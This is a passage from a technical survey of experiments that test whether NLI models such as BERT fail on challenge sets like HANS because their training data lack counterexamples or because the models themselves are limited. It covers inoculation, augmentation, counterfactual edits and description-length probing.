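BERT's scores on the dative examples resemble its scores on HANS. In both, the two sentences share most of their words, and BERT almost always predicts "entailment". On the number examples, it almost never predicts "neutral".

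Rozen and colleagues first ran ordinary inoculation. The training and test sets shared no templates, but both contained simple and complex sentences and the same range of numbers. They averaged the results over five splits. With up to 4,000 dative examples, accuracy on contradictions rose from near 0% to about 90%, while the MNLI score fell by about 2 points. BERT needed about 10,000 number examples before it seemed to have learned the comparison, and it was almost perfect after 100,000. The MNLI score fell further here, by up to 6.5 points. By Liu and colleagues' criteria, both failures look like data gaps.

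They then varied one property at a time. To vary grammar, they sorted the templates by sentence length and by how deeply the key word sits in the grammatical structure. Simple sentences have fewer than 16 words and complex ones more than 25. BERT did well on simple dative sentences whichever kind it had trained on, but it did worse on complex ones when it had trained on simple sentences instead of complex ones. To vary the verb, they held the templates fixed, and BERT did about as well on a verb it had not seen in fine-tuning as on one it had. The dative failure is therefore still a data gap, but the examples that fill it must include complex sentences and don't need a wide range of verbs.

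Numbers gave the opposite pattern. Grammar made little difference, at most 3.2 points after 3,000 examples. But when Rozen and colleagues trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on 60 to 79 or 200 to 299, accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have levelled off. Numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 gave much the same result as 200 to 299. BERT did far better on new examples from the range it had trained on. Rozen and colleagues concluded that it had mostly memorised pairs of numbers instead of learning how to compare them. They reversed the first verdict and attributed the failure to an inherent weakness of the model.

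Memorisation is plausible for the narrow range, because the numbers from 30 to 49 form only 400 ordered pairs, and 20,000 examples can cover them many times over. Memorisation is less likely to explain the ordinary test, where the numbers ran from 2 to 999. That range has almost a million ordered pairs, and if the examples were spread fairly evenly, 10,000 of them could cover only about 1%.

The experiment may also fail the fairness condition, because examples with numbers from 30 to 49 never show that 250 is more than 210. BERT would have to know this from pretraining. The experiment is good evidence that BERT did not learn a general rule from a narrow range, but weaker evidence that it could not learn one from more varied numbers.

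A model might also recognise some contradictions in the dative set without reading the premise, because a hypothesis such as "The allies have promised to lend Italy" is odd on its own. A hypothesis-only baseline, which is a model trained and tested without the premises, would show how many.

### Negation and new word pairs

A test can be hard and still fair. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied how "not" reverses an entailment. "Holding flowers" entails "holding plants", but "not holding plants" entails "not holding flowers". They took sentences from SNLI and replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one that also occurs in the SNLI training data. Each resulting pair appears in both orders, once as entailment and once as neutral, so the labels are exactly balanced.

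Models trained on SNLI did well on the 1,476 examples without "not" and very badly on the 1,202 with it. BERT scored 94.4% on the first group and 2.2% on the second. Only 38 SNLI training examples have a negation in both sentences. Adding MNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, barely changed the results. Many examples of a construction help little if they don't show the inference being tested.

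For inoculation, the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 1,000 examples with "not" and tested them on 200 others whose replaced nouns did not appear in the first set. The models could already identify how the new nouns were related, since they did well on the sentences without "not". The fine-tuning examples also showed "not" reversing the same relation between other nouns. To succeed on the test, the models had to apply that reversal to the new nouns.

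| Model | Negated examples, before | After | SNLI, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW (averages the word representations) | 22.9% | 95.5% | 78.9% | 65.9% |
| BiLSTM (reads in both directions) | 37.9% | 93.5% | 81.6% | 74.6% |
| ESIM | 39.4% | 96.2% | 87.9% | 56.9% |
| BERT | 2.2% | 90.0% | 90.8% | 90.5% |

All four models solved the new task, but only BERT kept its SNLI score. The other models' losses matter because every fine-tuning example contained "not", so a model could have passed by reversing the relation in every sentence, with or without "not". BERT probably didn't do this, since its SNLI score held steady. A test set that mixed negated and ordinary sentences would test for this directly.

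Pretraining evidently supplied the relations between nouns. In a control with pretraining but no SNLI training, BERT scored 96.7% and ESIM, which uses pretrained word representations, scored 98.0%. In a second control with neither, BERT scored 62.3% and ESIM scored 35.5%. Chance is 50%, so BERT's 62.3% suggests that the set contains a few cues.

The researchers also looked for the rule inside the fine-tuned BERT. They took the internal representation of the replaced noun from one example and inserted it while BERT processed another. If that representation encodes the relation between the two nouns, BERT's answer should flip when the two examples have opposite relations and stay the same otherwise. After about seven million such swaps at one location, they found four groups of examples, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 members, in which every swap had the predicted effect. A group larger than 20 would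 almost never arise by chance. This is direct but partial evidence that BERT applies the general rule, because the four groups cover only about 9% of the dataset. The researchers searched only one location fully and could have missed larger groups.

### Human edits and why they often fail to transfer

Templates are cheap to write, at about $7.50 each at Rozen and colleagues' pay rate, and they yield thousands of examples, but the range of sentences is narrow. Rewriting corpus sentences by hand, as in the negation study, gives more natural text but fewer examples. People can also make the smallest edit to an existing example that changes its label, which produces what researchers call counterfactually augmented data. This should teach a model exactly which words matter, since everything else in the pair stays the same.

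Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether training on counterfactual edits helps RoBERTa generalize. Crowdworkers had edited 1,700 SNLI examples to produce a set of 8,300, including the originals. Models trained on this set did no better on MNLI than models trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. On sentences with a meaningless negation added, the models trained on the edited set did worse than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The edited set contained only about 70% as many different four-word phrases as the ordinary set, because small edits repeat most of the text.

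Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explained the failure by sorting the edits into types. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples plus 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples:

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Negation |
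|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on replaced or inserted words improved performance on the same type of edit and hurt it on every other type shown. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because this type is broad and overlaps with the others. If all the edits change a verb, such as "eating" to "drinking", the model can learn to rely only on verbs and miss a change from "two children" to "three children", which it might have detected after ordinary training.

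Joshi and He derived the same effect in a simple linear model. Each example has valid features, whose link to the label always holds, and spurious features, whose link to the label may break. If the edits change all the valid features and leave the spurious ones alone, the spurious features no longer predict the label, and the best-fitting model gives them zero weight. If the edits change only some of the valid features, the rest also stay the same while the label flips, so they look spurious too.

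Let μ be the average strength of all the valid features, scaled so that ‖μ‖² = 1, and let μ₁ be the part of it that belongs to the edited features. With the spurious features equally strong and all variances equal to one, training on the edited data gives a larger error than training on the original data whenever:

‖μ₁‖² < (1 + √13) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.77

In this model, edits that cover less than about three-quarters of the valid signal do more harm than good.

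Variety also helps in practice. With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit. But the advantage over ordinary data disappeared above roughly 2,000 examples, which suggests that crowdworkers kept making the same kinds of edit. The advantage also depended on the model. Training on the edited data instead of ordinary SNLI raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

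Human edits can also strengthen an existing heuristic. Joshi and He found that hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the originals. On a challenge set where negation is misleading, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on ordinary data. The link between word overlap and entailment also grew stronger. If a model does poorly on new examples after fine-tuning on human edits, the edits may be the cause, so the result is poor evidence of a model limitation.

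### Examples written by language models

Language models can produce edits in bulk, and the designer can control which part of each pair they change. Román Jaimes kept the hypothesis fixed and had GPT-5 mini change the premise until the label flipped. For example, if the premise is changed so that the boys are jumping on a trampoline inside, the label for "The boys are outside" changes from entailed to contradicted. Each suspicious phrase in a hypothesis then occurs equally often with two different labels. Two models checked the edits, and he discarded any that they did not both approve.

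He fine-tuned ELECTRA-Small on 14,631 such pairs, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary SNLI data that he redrew on every pass. The share of test pairs where the model got both versions right rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while SNLI accuracy fell by a point, to 88.4%. The same procedure generated the test pairs, so part of the gain may come from learning GPT-5 mini's editing style.

Making a cue uninformative doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore it. In *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures*, Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues (2020) trained models on SWAG, a dataset where the task is to choose what happens next from several options. Word overlap is almost uninformative in SWAG, since a model that used nothing else scored 26%, about the same as guessing. Yet the trained models fell below chance when one wrong option reused the words of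 the premise, such as "a key holds up someone" after "Someone holds up a key". Moosavi and colleagues recommend testing any remedy on more than one challenge set and more than one model.

Results from other model-written data are mixed. *DISCO* (2022) used GPT-3 to write edits of ambiguous SNLI examples, and training on them improved most robustness scores. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), adding model-written edits made models consistently less robust on English NLI, but edits in several languages helped with Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

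Zhang and Pavlick had Llama 2 7B write new examples in the style of MNLI, without asking for counterexamples. Of the entailed pairs, 3.9% had full word overlap, compared with 1.6% in MNLI. Fine-tuning on these examples usually helped HANS scores less, or hurt them more, than fine-tuning on the same amount of real MNLI data, though it did not consistently lower them. A designer who generates examples with a language model should therefore check them for the heuristic under study.

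### Selecting examples by how the model learns them

In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) selected the most useful examples from an existing challenge set instead of writing new ones. They trained ELECTRA-Small on Adversarial SQuAD for five passes and recorded its score on each question after each pass. They classed the questions whose scores varied most as ambiguous and used them as the inoculation set. They compared this method with random selection and with using only questions that had a distractor sentence.

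Because the distractor in Adversarial SQuAD always comes last, they also built a control set by shuffling the sentences of each paragraph. TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions, served as an outside test. The scores are in F1:

| Inoculation set | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Shuffled version | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 random examples | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
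| 700 examples with distractors | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 ambiguous examples | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

Random selection closed 67% of the gap on Adversarial SQuAD but only 28% on the shuffled version. Much of the apparent recovery therefore depended on the position of the distractor, as Liu and colleagues had suspected. Selecting ambiguous examples closed more of the gap on both sets (81% and 40%), but position still had a large effect.

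The advantage of ambiguous examples is less certain than it appears from these figures. Chen and Tanrikulu do not mention holding out any of the challenge set, so the model may have trained on some of the test questions. The shuffled version has the same problem because it contains the same questions and answers. TriviaQA does not have this problem, and all three methods lowered the score on it, with random selection lowering it the least.

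## Adding HANS-style counterexamples to the training set

In augmentation, researchers add the counterexamples to the original training set and train a new model on the mixture, whereas inoculation fine-tunes a model already trained on the original data. For BERT, augmentation starts from the pretrained model, before any training on NLI data.

Inoculation tests whether a model that has already learned a heuristic can quickly unlearn it, while augmentation tests whether the model would have learned a better rule from a training set with more counterexamples, which is what a data gap means. Augmentation also keeps the original examples in training throughout, so the model is less likely to lose its original skill. However, each number of counterexamples tested needs a complete training run, and a few hundred counterexamples may have little influence among several hundred thousand ordinary examples.

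### Mixed and sequential training

Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, used the same counterexamples both ways. Their main task was FEVER, where a model reads a claim and some evidence from Wikipedia, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Models can often guess the label from the claim alone. The counterexamples remove this cue by pairing each claim with one passage that supports it and another that refutes it. The researchers had about 700 of them for training, less than 1% of the size of the FEVER training set. The scores are averages over five copies of each model:

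| Model | Counterexamples: none added | Mixed in | Trained on afterwards | FEVER: none added | Mixed in | Trained on afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 68.4% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 79.9% | 79.6% | 70.8% |
| BERT | 74.8% | 79.2% | 87.1% | 86.9% | 86.9% | 78.8% |
| RoBERTa | 78.3% | 87.0% | 91.0% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 82.5% |

Mixing barely reduced performance on FEVER but brought a smaller recovery. BERT gained about 4 points from mixing and 12 from sequential training, a difference Thorne and Vlachos attributed to dilution. A researcher who had tried only mixing might have concluded that BERT could barely learn from these examples. A weak recovery is therefore poor evidence of a model limitation when counterexamples make up a small share of the training data.

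The loss from sequential training is also partly an artefact. None of the 700 examples has the label for insufficient evidence, so the model stops using a label that FEVER requires. To limit such losses, Thorne and Vlachos tried elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the original task:

loss = loss on the new examples + Σ (λ ÷ 2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

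Here θᵢ* is the value of a weight before fine-tuning, θᵢ is its current value, Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the original predictions are to that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. BERT scored 82.2% on FEVER with the penalty and 78.8% without it, while its score on the counterexamples was only slightly lower with the penalty, at 85.1% rather than 87.1%. Fine-tuning ESIM on the numerical reasoning set from the inoculation experiments lowered its MNLI accuracy from 77.9% to 76.8% with the penalty and to 75.4% without it. The loss on an original test therefore depends on the training method as well as on the examples.

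Counterexamples can work just as well when mixed with ordinary data. When Román Jaimes trained a model on his model-written pairs and an equal amount of ordinary data, it lost only a point of SNLI accuracy. A model trained on the pairs alone got no more test pairs fully right, and its SNLI accuracy fell by more than five points, to 84.1%. Only a sixth of his pairs are neutral, compared with a third in SNLI, which could account for some of the larger loss.

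### The 2019 HANS experiment

Thorne and Vlachos left HANS out of their comparison because models can do well on it without forgetting the original task. McCoy and colleagues had already shown this for BERT and ESIM. They generated 30,000 new examples from the thirty HANS templates, none of them identical to a test example, and added them to MNLI. The additions were about 8% of the size of the MNLI training set. Half were counterexamples, so the model saw 15,000 cases against the heuristics where MNLI alone has 261. The researchers then retrained all four models:

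| Model | Overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong | Heuristic gives the right answer | MNLI before | MNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 26% | 74% | 100% | 94–98% | 72.4% | 66.0% |
| ESIM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99–100% | 77.3% | 77.6% |
| SPINN | 90% | 100% | 100% | 92–100% | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| BERT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.1% | 84.4% |

Most of these HANS scores were below 10% before augmentation. BERT and ESIM recovered completely and lost nothing on MNLI. SPINN recovered almost completely but lost about 3 points on MNLI. DA lost over 6 points and still failed most of the overlap cases, as we would expect from a model that doesn't represent word order.

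BERT and ESIM can fit such examples, which rules out the simplest kind of model limitation. But they may not have learned grammar, because the training set contained about 1,000 examples of every template in the test, and a model could have learned thirty separate patterns instead. This is a serious possibility because ESIM scored perfectly without any of BERT's pretraining on ordinary text.

### Withholding some of the templates

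To test for memorised templates, McCoy and colleagues ran five further experiments. In each one they left six of the thirty templates out of the added data and tested the model on those six. Every template was left out once. The table shows some of BERT's results:

| Withheld construction | Heuristic wrong: MNLI only | With other templates added | Heuristic right: MNLI only | With other templates added |
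|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs ("probably", "certainly") | 8% | 84% | 100% | 96% |
| Prepositional phrases | 25% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative clauses | 18% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| Clauses after a verb ("said that", "remembered that") | 22% | 98% | 99% | 43% |
| Clauses after "unless" or "because" | 50% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Passives | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

BERT did well on sentences with adverbs like "probably" and "certainly", though it had seen no HANS-style examples of either kind. "Probably the artists saw the authors" does not entail that the artists saw them, while "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager" does entail that they advised the manager. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the other templates taught BERT to stop accepting every clause in the premise and to attend to the particular adverb. BERT must have learned what the adverbs mean from pretraining or from MNLI.

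The higher score of 100% on "unless" clauses is much weaker evidence of improvement, since BERT also rejected 97% of the valid inferences from "because" clauses. It seems to have rejected inferences from nearly every clause introduced by such a word. A gain on counterexamples is convincing only if the model still accepts similar examples where the inference is valid.

BERT scored 0% on both the valid and the invalid passive inferences. The researchers withheld the two templates in separate experiments, and each time the augmentation created a new shortcut. When they withheld the valid inferences, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" paired with "The tourists supported the authors", the added passives left in the training data were all labeled non-entailment, and BERT apparently learned to give every passive that label. When they withheld the invalid inferences instead, BERT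 labeled them all entailment.

BERT's average accuracy rose from about 12% to 56% across all fifteen withheld counterexample templates, but fell from 98% to 73% across the fifteen templates where the heuristic is right. Some of what BERT learned from augmentation clearly carries over to new constructions, but much less than the perfect scores in the main experiment suggest.

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on sentence pairs that Dasgupta and colleagues published in 2018. These pairs swap the two sides of a comparison, so that one sentence says the cat is not nastier than the dog and the other says the reverse. HANS contains no comparisons and uses different vocabulary. After training with all thirty templates, BERT's accuracy on the counterexamples rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. It still got every valid inference right, so a general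 tendency to answer "non-entailment" cannot explain the gain. McCoy and colleagues suspect that short sentences benefited more because most HANS sentences are short.

### A smaller dose and one construction

The 2019 experiment used thousands of examples from many constructions, so it could not show whether BERT already had the relevant knowledge or learned it from the added examples. Min and colleagues used far fewer examples and usually one type of change, because their two hypotheses then predict different results. Wide improvement would favour the Missed Connection Hypothesis (BERT has the syntax but does not use it), and little or no transfer would favour the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis (BERT lacks the syntax).

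They made the new examples from MNLI sentences. They searched for sentences with a subject, a verb and one object, leaving out pronouns and the verbs "be" and "have", and changed them in one of two ways:

- Inversion swaps the subject and object, so "The detective followed the suspect" becomes "The suspect followed the detective". The new sentence usually describes a different event, so they labelled the pair neutral.
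- Passivization produces "The suspect was followed by the detective", which means the same as the original. Combining it with inversion gives "The detective was followed by the suspect", which does not.

They also varied the premise. One version kept the MNLI premise and changed only the hypothesis. The other used the original hypothesis as the premise and the changed sentence as the hypothesis. In the second version, the two sentences of an inversion pair have almost exactly the same words, so the pair directly contradicts the overlap heuristic.

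A control condition shuffled the words of both sentences at random and gave each pair a random label. If BERT only needed to learn that words are uninformative without their order, this should have helped too.

The sets contained 101, 405 or 1,215 examples. Min and colleagues added each set to MNLI and trained BERT five times on the result, or fifteen times for the most successful method. As a baseline they used 100 copies of BERT trained on MNLI alone, from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. MNLI accuracy stayed at about 84% in every condition. The average scores on overlap counterexamples in HANS were:

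| Added examples | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, MNLI premise kept | 7% | 40% | 44% |
| Inversion, premise replaced | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| Passivization, MNLI premise kept | 23% | 35% | 54% |
| Passivization, premise replaced | 41% | 43% | 31% |
| Both changes, MNLI premise kept | 42% | 25% | 36% |
| Both changes, premise replaced | 32% | 64% | 71% |
| Random shuffling | 26% | 19% | 35% |

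The baseline was 28%, higher than the 16% that BERT scored in the original HANS experiment, because copies of the same model vary widely on this test. This variation probably also explains the irregular scores in several rows. Inversion with a replaced premise still stands out. Shuffling gave no reliable benefit, so BERT needed examples in which a grammatical change affects the meaning.

Adding 101 inversions to the training set raised BERT's score on the HANS subject/object swaps from 19% to 53%, and adding 405 raised it to 100%. The added sentences came from real text and used different words from HANS, so BERT had not just memorised a HANS template. But the researchers drew each set of sentences only once and trained multiple copies of BERT on it, so the experiment doesn't show how much the result depends on which 405 sentences they picked.

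Transfer to other constructions matters more for deciding between the two hypotheses. The table shows how adding 1,215 inversions to the training set affected other constructions, including examples where the heuristic gives the right answer. The last column is the change in the average of the two scores, which stays near zero if the model merely shifts from one answer to the other.

| HANS examples | Heuristic wrong: before | After | Heuristic right: before | After | Change in the average |
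|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 41% | 89% | 100% | 86% | +17 points |
| Relative clauses | 33% | 83% | 99% | 89% | +20 points |
| Conjunctions | 45% | 81% | 83% | 66% | +9.5 points |
| Passives | 1% | 13% | 100% | 67% | −10.5 points |
| All subsequence cases | 5% | 23% | 99% | 85% | +2 points |
| All constituent cases | 13% | 18% | 99% | 97% | +1.5 points |

The gains on prepositional phrases and relative clauses are real improvements. BERT became much better at rejecting "The banker called the tourists" as an inference from "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", and still accepted most of the valid inferences from relative clauses. The gain on subsequence cases comes mostly from BERT answering "non-entailment" more often. Within that group, BERT improved most on pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary",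 where its score rose from 2% to 50%.

### Accuracy lost where the heuristic is right

Accuracy on HANS as a whole rose only from 57% to 62%, because BERT got worse on examples where the heuristic works. On overlap examples of this kind, its accuracy fell from 96% to 77%. Min and colleagues note that BERT then did about equally well whether the heuristic was right or wrong (77% and 73%), and take this as a sign that it had stopped using the heuristic.

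Label balance also matters. Every inversion example is non-entailment, so the set breaks the rule that no answer should be right every time. The set that combined inversion with passivization also contains entailed pairs. With 405 examples and a replaced premise, it scored 64% on the overlap counterexamples and 92% on the cases where overlap correctly predicts entailment. Inversion alone scored 71% and 77% with the same number of examples. The combined set had the better average, 78% against 74%, and scored higher on the whole of HANS, 65% against 63%. Min and colleagues call inversion alone the most effective method, but that is true only on the counterexamples.

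Some loss is to be expected even from a well-balanced set. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analysed a simple linear model that adds up evidence from one valid feature and several shortcuts. For a given group of examples, the model's margin is:

strength of the valid feature + strength of the shortcuts that favour the right answer − strength of the shortcuts that favour the wrong one

The model answers correctly when the margin is above zero. Suppose the valid feature has strength 1, a helpful shortcut has strength 3 and a harmful one has strength 2. The margin is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2, so the answer is right. If training removes the helpful shortcut, the margin falls to −1 and the answer becomes wrong, although the valid feature is as strong as before. In this toy model, removing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst-performing group, but it can lower accuracy on others.

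If BERT behaves similarly, some of the HANS answers it lost had been right only because they happened to match the heuristic, and the drop would reveal a weakness that was already there. The comparison is loose because Alavi assumes training in which the shortcut carries no information, while a few hundred inversions only weaken it. In his simulations, when the shortcut was removed from only half the training inputs, 35% of the predicted losses appeared.

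### Whether BERT already had the knowledge

Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already had much of the syntax it needed. A few hundred swapped sentences contain no information about relative clauses, so BERT's ability to handle them must have come from somewhere else.

Wide transfer alone is not enough to support this conclusion. In the withheld-template experiments, ESIM, which lacks BERT's kind of pretraining, improved from 0% to 100% on withheld swaps and from 0% to 96% on withheld prepositional phrases by learning from the other templates. But it scored only 4% on withheld relative clauses, while BERT scored 84%. Pretraining is a plausible reason for that difference, though the two models also differ in design.

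The argument therefore depends heavily on the number of added examples being small. The 405 examples equal only about 0.1% of MNLI. But MNLI has only 261 counterexamples to the overlap heuristic, so adding 405 brings the total to about two and a half times the original number. This is little data for teaching BERT grammar, but it adds a lot of evidence against the heuristic. That fits the Missed Connection Hypothesis well, since BERT would mainly need a reason to stop relying on overlap.

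Min and colleagues did not use the same small sets to train a model that had no pretraining. If such a model had improved as much on relative clauses, BERT's improvement could not be attributed to the syntax it learned in pretraining.

It's also unclear how abstract BERT's knowledge is. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT drew on abstract syntactic representations, but it could produce much of the same pattern with a simpler rule, which is to reject the hypothesis if a noun has moved to the other side of the verb. Every inversion example fits this rule. The rule also gives the right answer for the typical HANS counterexamples with prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions. For instance, "banker" comes after "called" in the premise "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" but before it in the hypothesis "The banker called the tourists".

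The same rule gives the wrong answer on both invalid and valid passives. It accepts the invalid inference from "The senators were helped by the managers" to "The senators helped the managers" because each noun stays on its own side of the verb. It rejects the valid inference from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors" because both nouns change sides. After augmentation, BERT scored 13% on the invalid passives, and its score on the valid ones fell from 100% to 67%. These scores are roughly what BERT would get if it had partly learned the rule. BERT must also have learned something else, because the rule does not explain its improvement on "heard the secretary resigned", where no noun moves.

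Min and colleagues explain the passives differently, suggesting that pretraining may have given BERT only a weak representation of this construction, which would make it a case of Representational Inadequacy. The low score is compatible with this explanation but doesn't establish it. It shows that what BERT learned from inversions did not extend to passives. Adding more inversions did not help, as the score was 29% with 405 inversions and 13% with 1,215.

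BERT can learn passives, since it got all of them right when McCoy and colleagues included both kinds in the training data. But that data had about 1,000 examples of each template, so BERT may have learned the construction from those examples instead of already knowing it.

The passivization examples from Min and colleagues did not settle the matter either. After training on 1,215 of them, BERT scored only 1% on the HANS passives. But those examples put the passive sentence in the hypothesis, while HANS puts it in the premise, so BERT also had to apply what it learned in the opposite direction. A better test would train BERT on small, balanced sets with passive premises and measure how many examples it needs. If a few dozen were enough and the improvement spread to new passive forms, a missing connection would be the better explanation.

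Methods that add no counterexamples give better evidence for unused knowledge. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on MNLI using product of experts. This method combines BERT's predictions during training with those of a deliberately biased model, so BERT gains less by learning the same bias. BERT's score on the overlap counterexamples rose from 10% to 54%, while accuracy where the heuristic is right stayed above 97%. The necessary information must have come from pretraining or from MNLI itself. The scores varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 19 points for the improved model.

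### Newer language models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test parts of the same argument on larger models, though none of those below repeats the inversion experiment. Zhang and Pavlick ran augmentation in reverse. They further trained Llama 2 7B models, most of them already trained on MNLI, on model-written examples selected so that full word overlap always meant entailment. Accuracy on the overlap counterexamples in HANS fell sharply towards zero. The balance of training examples therefore still strongly affects the heuristic in a model much larger than BERT.

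Gao and colleagues tried to reduce the heuristic in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B without adding counterexamples. They wrote one good and one misleading piece of advice about the task. Training then encouraged the correct answer when the good advice came before an example, and discouraged it when the misleading advice did. At test time the models received no advice. Llama's score on HANS counterexamples rose from 39% to 48% and Qwen's from 45% to 50%, while their scores fell by about a point or less where entailment is correct. As with product of experts, the models improved without seeing new examples of the grammar, which suggests that they had some knowledge they were not using. But both still failed about half the counterexamples, and these results don't show whether the models need new knowledge to get those right or only stronger training.

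Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, found much weaker transfer. They generated NLI examples for eight English constructions. One was the resultative, as in "She hammered the metal flat", where the hammering makes the metal flat. The sentence "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" has the same form, but the burying does not make the scholars alive. The researchers fine-tuned two models on the eight constructions, then tested them on hand-written examples of those constructions and on look-alikes with different meanings:

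| Model | Trained constructions, before | After | Look-alikes, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 66% | 33% | 39% |
| Mistral 8B | 49% | 63% | 36% | 37% |

Chance is about 33%, and people score 83% on the look-alikes. Mackintosh and colleagues conclude that the models have a fundamental limitation in abstracting meaning. There is reason to doubt this, because the training data teach the meaning of the resultative without contrasting it with sentences that share its form. A model could learn to read every such sentence as a resultative. BERT made the same kind of mistake when the passives added to its training set all had the same label.

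The examples were also too easy in another way, because a model could learn to solve many of them by comparing words. This is close to the heuristic that HANS exposes. One of the researchers checked 100 examples by hand and found that many entailed hypotheses nearly repeated the premise, and many contradictions differed from it by a single opposite word. Before concluding that the models are limited, one would need to train them on both constructions and test them on new verbs.

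## How many counterexamples and training runs are needed

Min and colleagues inferred that BERT already had much of the relevant syntax because a few hundred inversions were enough to get the model to use it. A model should need fewer counterexamples when it can easily extract the right feature (a property of the input, such as which noun is the subject), so the number needed is itself evidence about what the model already had. This inference requires a measure of how easily the model can extract a feature and an estimate of how much its scores vary by chance between training runs.

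### Measuring how easily a model can extract a feature

Researchers usually test for a feature by training a small classifier, called a probe, to detect it from the model's internal representations. But with enough training, a probe can reach high accuracy even on a feature that is hard to find. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes also measuring the effort needed to reach that accuracy. Its measure is description length, the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the representations.

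In the prequential version, sender and receiver agree on a type of classifier and divide the examples into blocks. The sender transmits the first block of labels without any model. Both sides then train the classifier on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far before each further block. The total length is:

L = t₁ × log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i + 1, given their representations)

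Here K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and pᵢ is the classifier trained on the first i blocks. The sum runs over every block after the first. Encoding a label takes 1 bit if the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 50%, 0.15 bits at 90%, and 0.014 bits at 99%.

As a hypothetical example, take 800 examples with two labels and two features, one easy to extract and one hard. For simplicity, the classifier gives every correct label in a block the same probability:

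| Examples sent | Examples trained on | Easy feature: probability | Bits | Hard feature: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 50% | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 90% | 15 | 50% | 100 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 99% | 3 | 60% | 147 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 99% | 6 | 90% | 61 |
| Total | | | 124 | | 408 |

Sending all the labels without a model would take 800 bits. A classifier trained on all 800 examples might detect both features almost perfectly, so its final accuracy would not show that their description lengths differ by a factor of three.

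Voita and Titov found a real case where accuracy is misleading. They trained probes on the lowest layer of ELMo, an older pretrained language model, to predict either each word's part of speech or a random tag they had assigned to it. The probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the parts of speech (93.7%). But the random tags took 302,000 bits to describe and the parts of speech only 173,000, so description length correctly showed that the parts of speech were easier to extract.

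### How a small dose can replace one bad rule with another

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, tested different doses on an artificial task where they controlled every feature. Each input is a sequence of ten numbers with the label 0 or 1. The shortcut is whether the number 2 appears anywhere in the sequence. The valid feature, which always determines the label, was one of four:

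| Valid feature | Bits needed to describe the learned rule |
|---|---|
| The number 1 appears somewhere | 280 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 80,000 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 120,000 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are the same | 250,000 |

They measured these lengths on 200,000 examples, whose labels would take 200,000 bits to send without a model. The length for the hardest feature is greater than 200,000 bits, which can happen when a classifier trained on a small early block of examples makes confident but wrong predictions on the next block.

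The base training set also had 200,000 sequences. Half contained both the valid feature and a 2, with the label 1, and half contained neither, with the label 0. The shortcut and the valid rule therefore both fit the data perfectly. Jha and colleagues then added two kinds of counterexample:

- Shortcut-only examples contain a 2 but not the valid feature, so their label is 0. The HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading are of this kind.
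- Valid-only examples have the valid feature but no 2, so their label is 1. The equivalent in NLI is an entailed pair with little word overlap.

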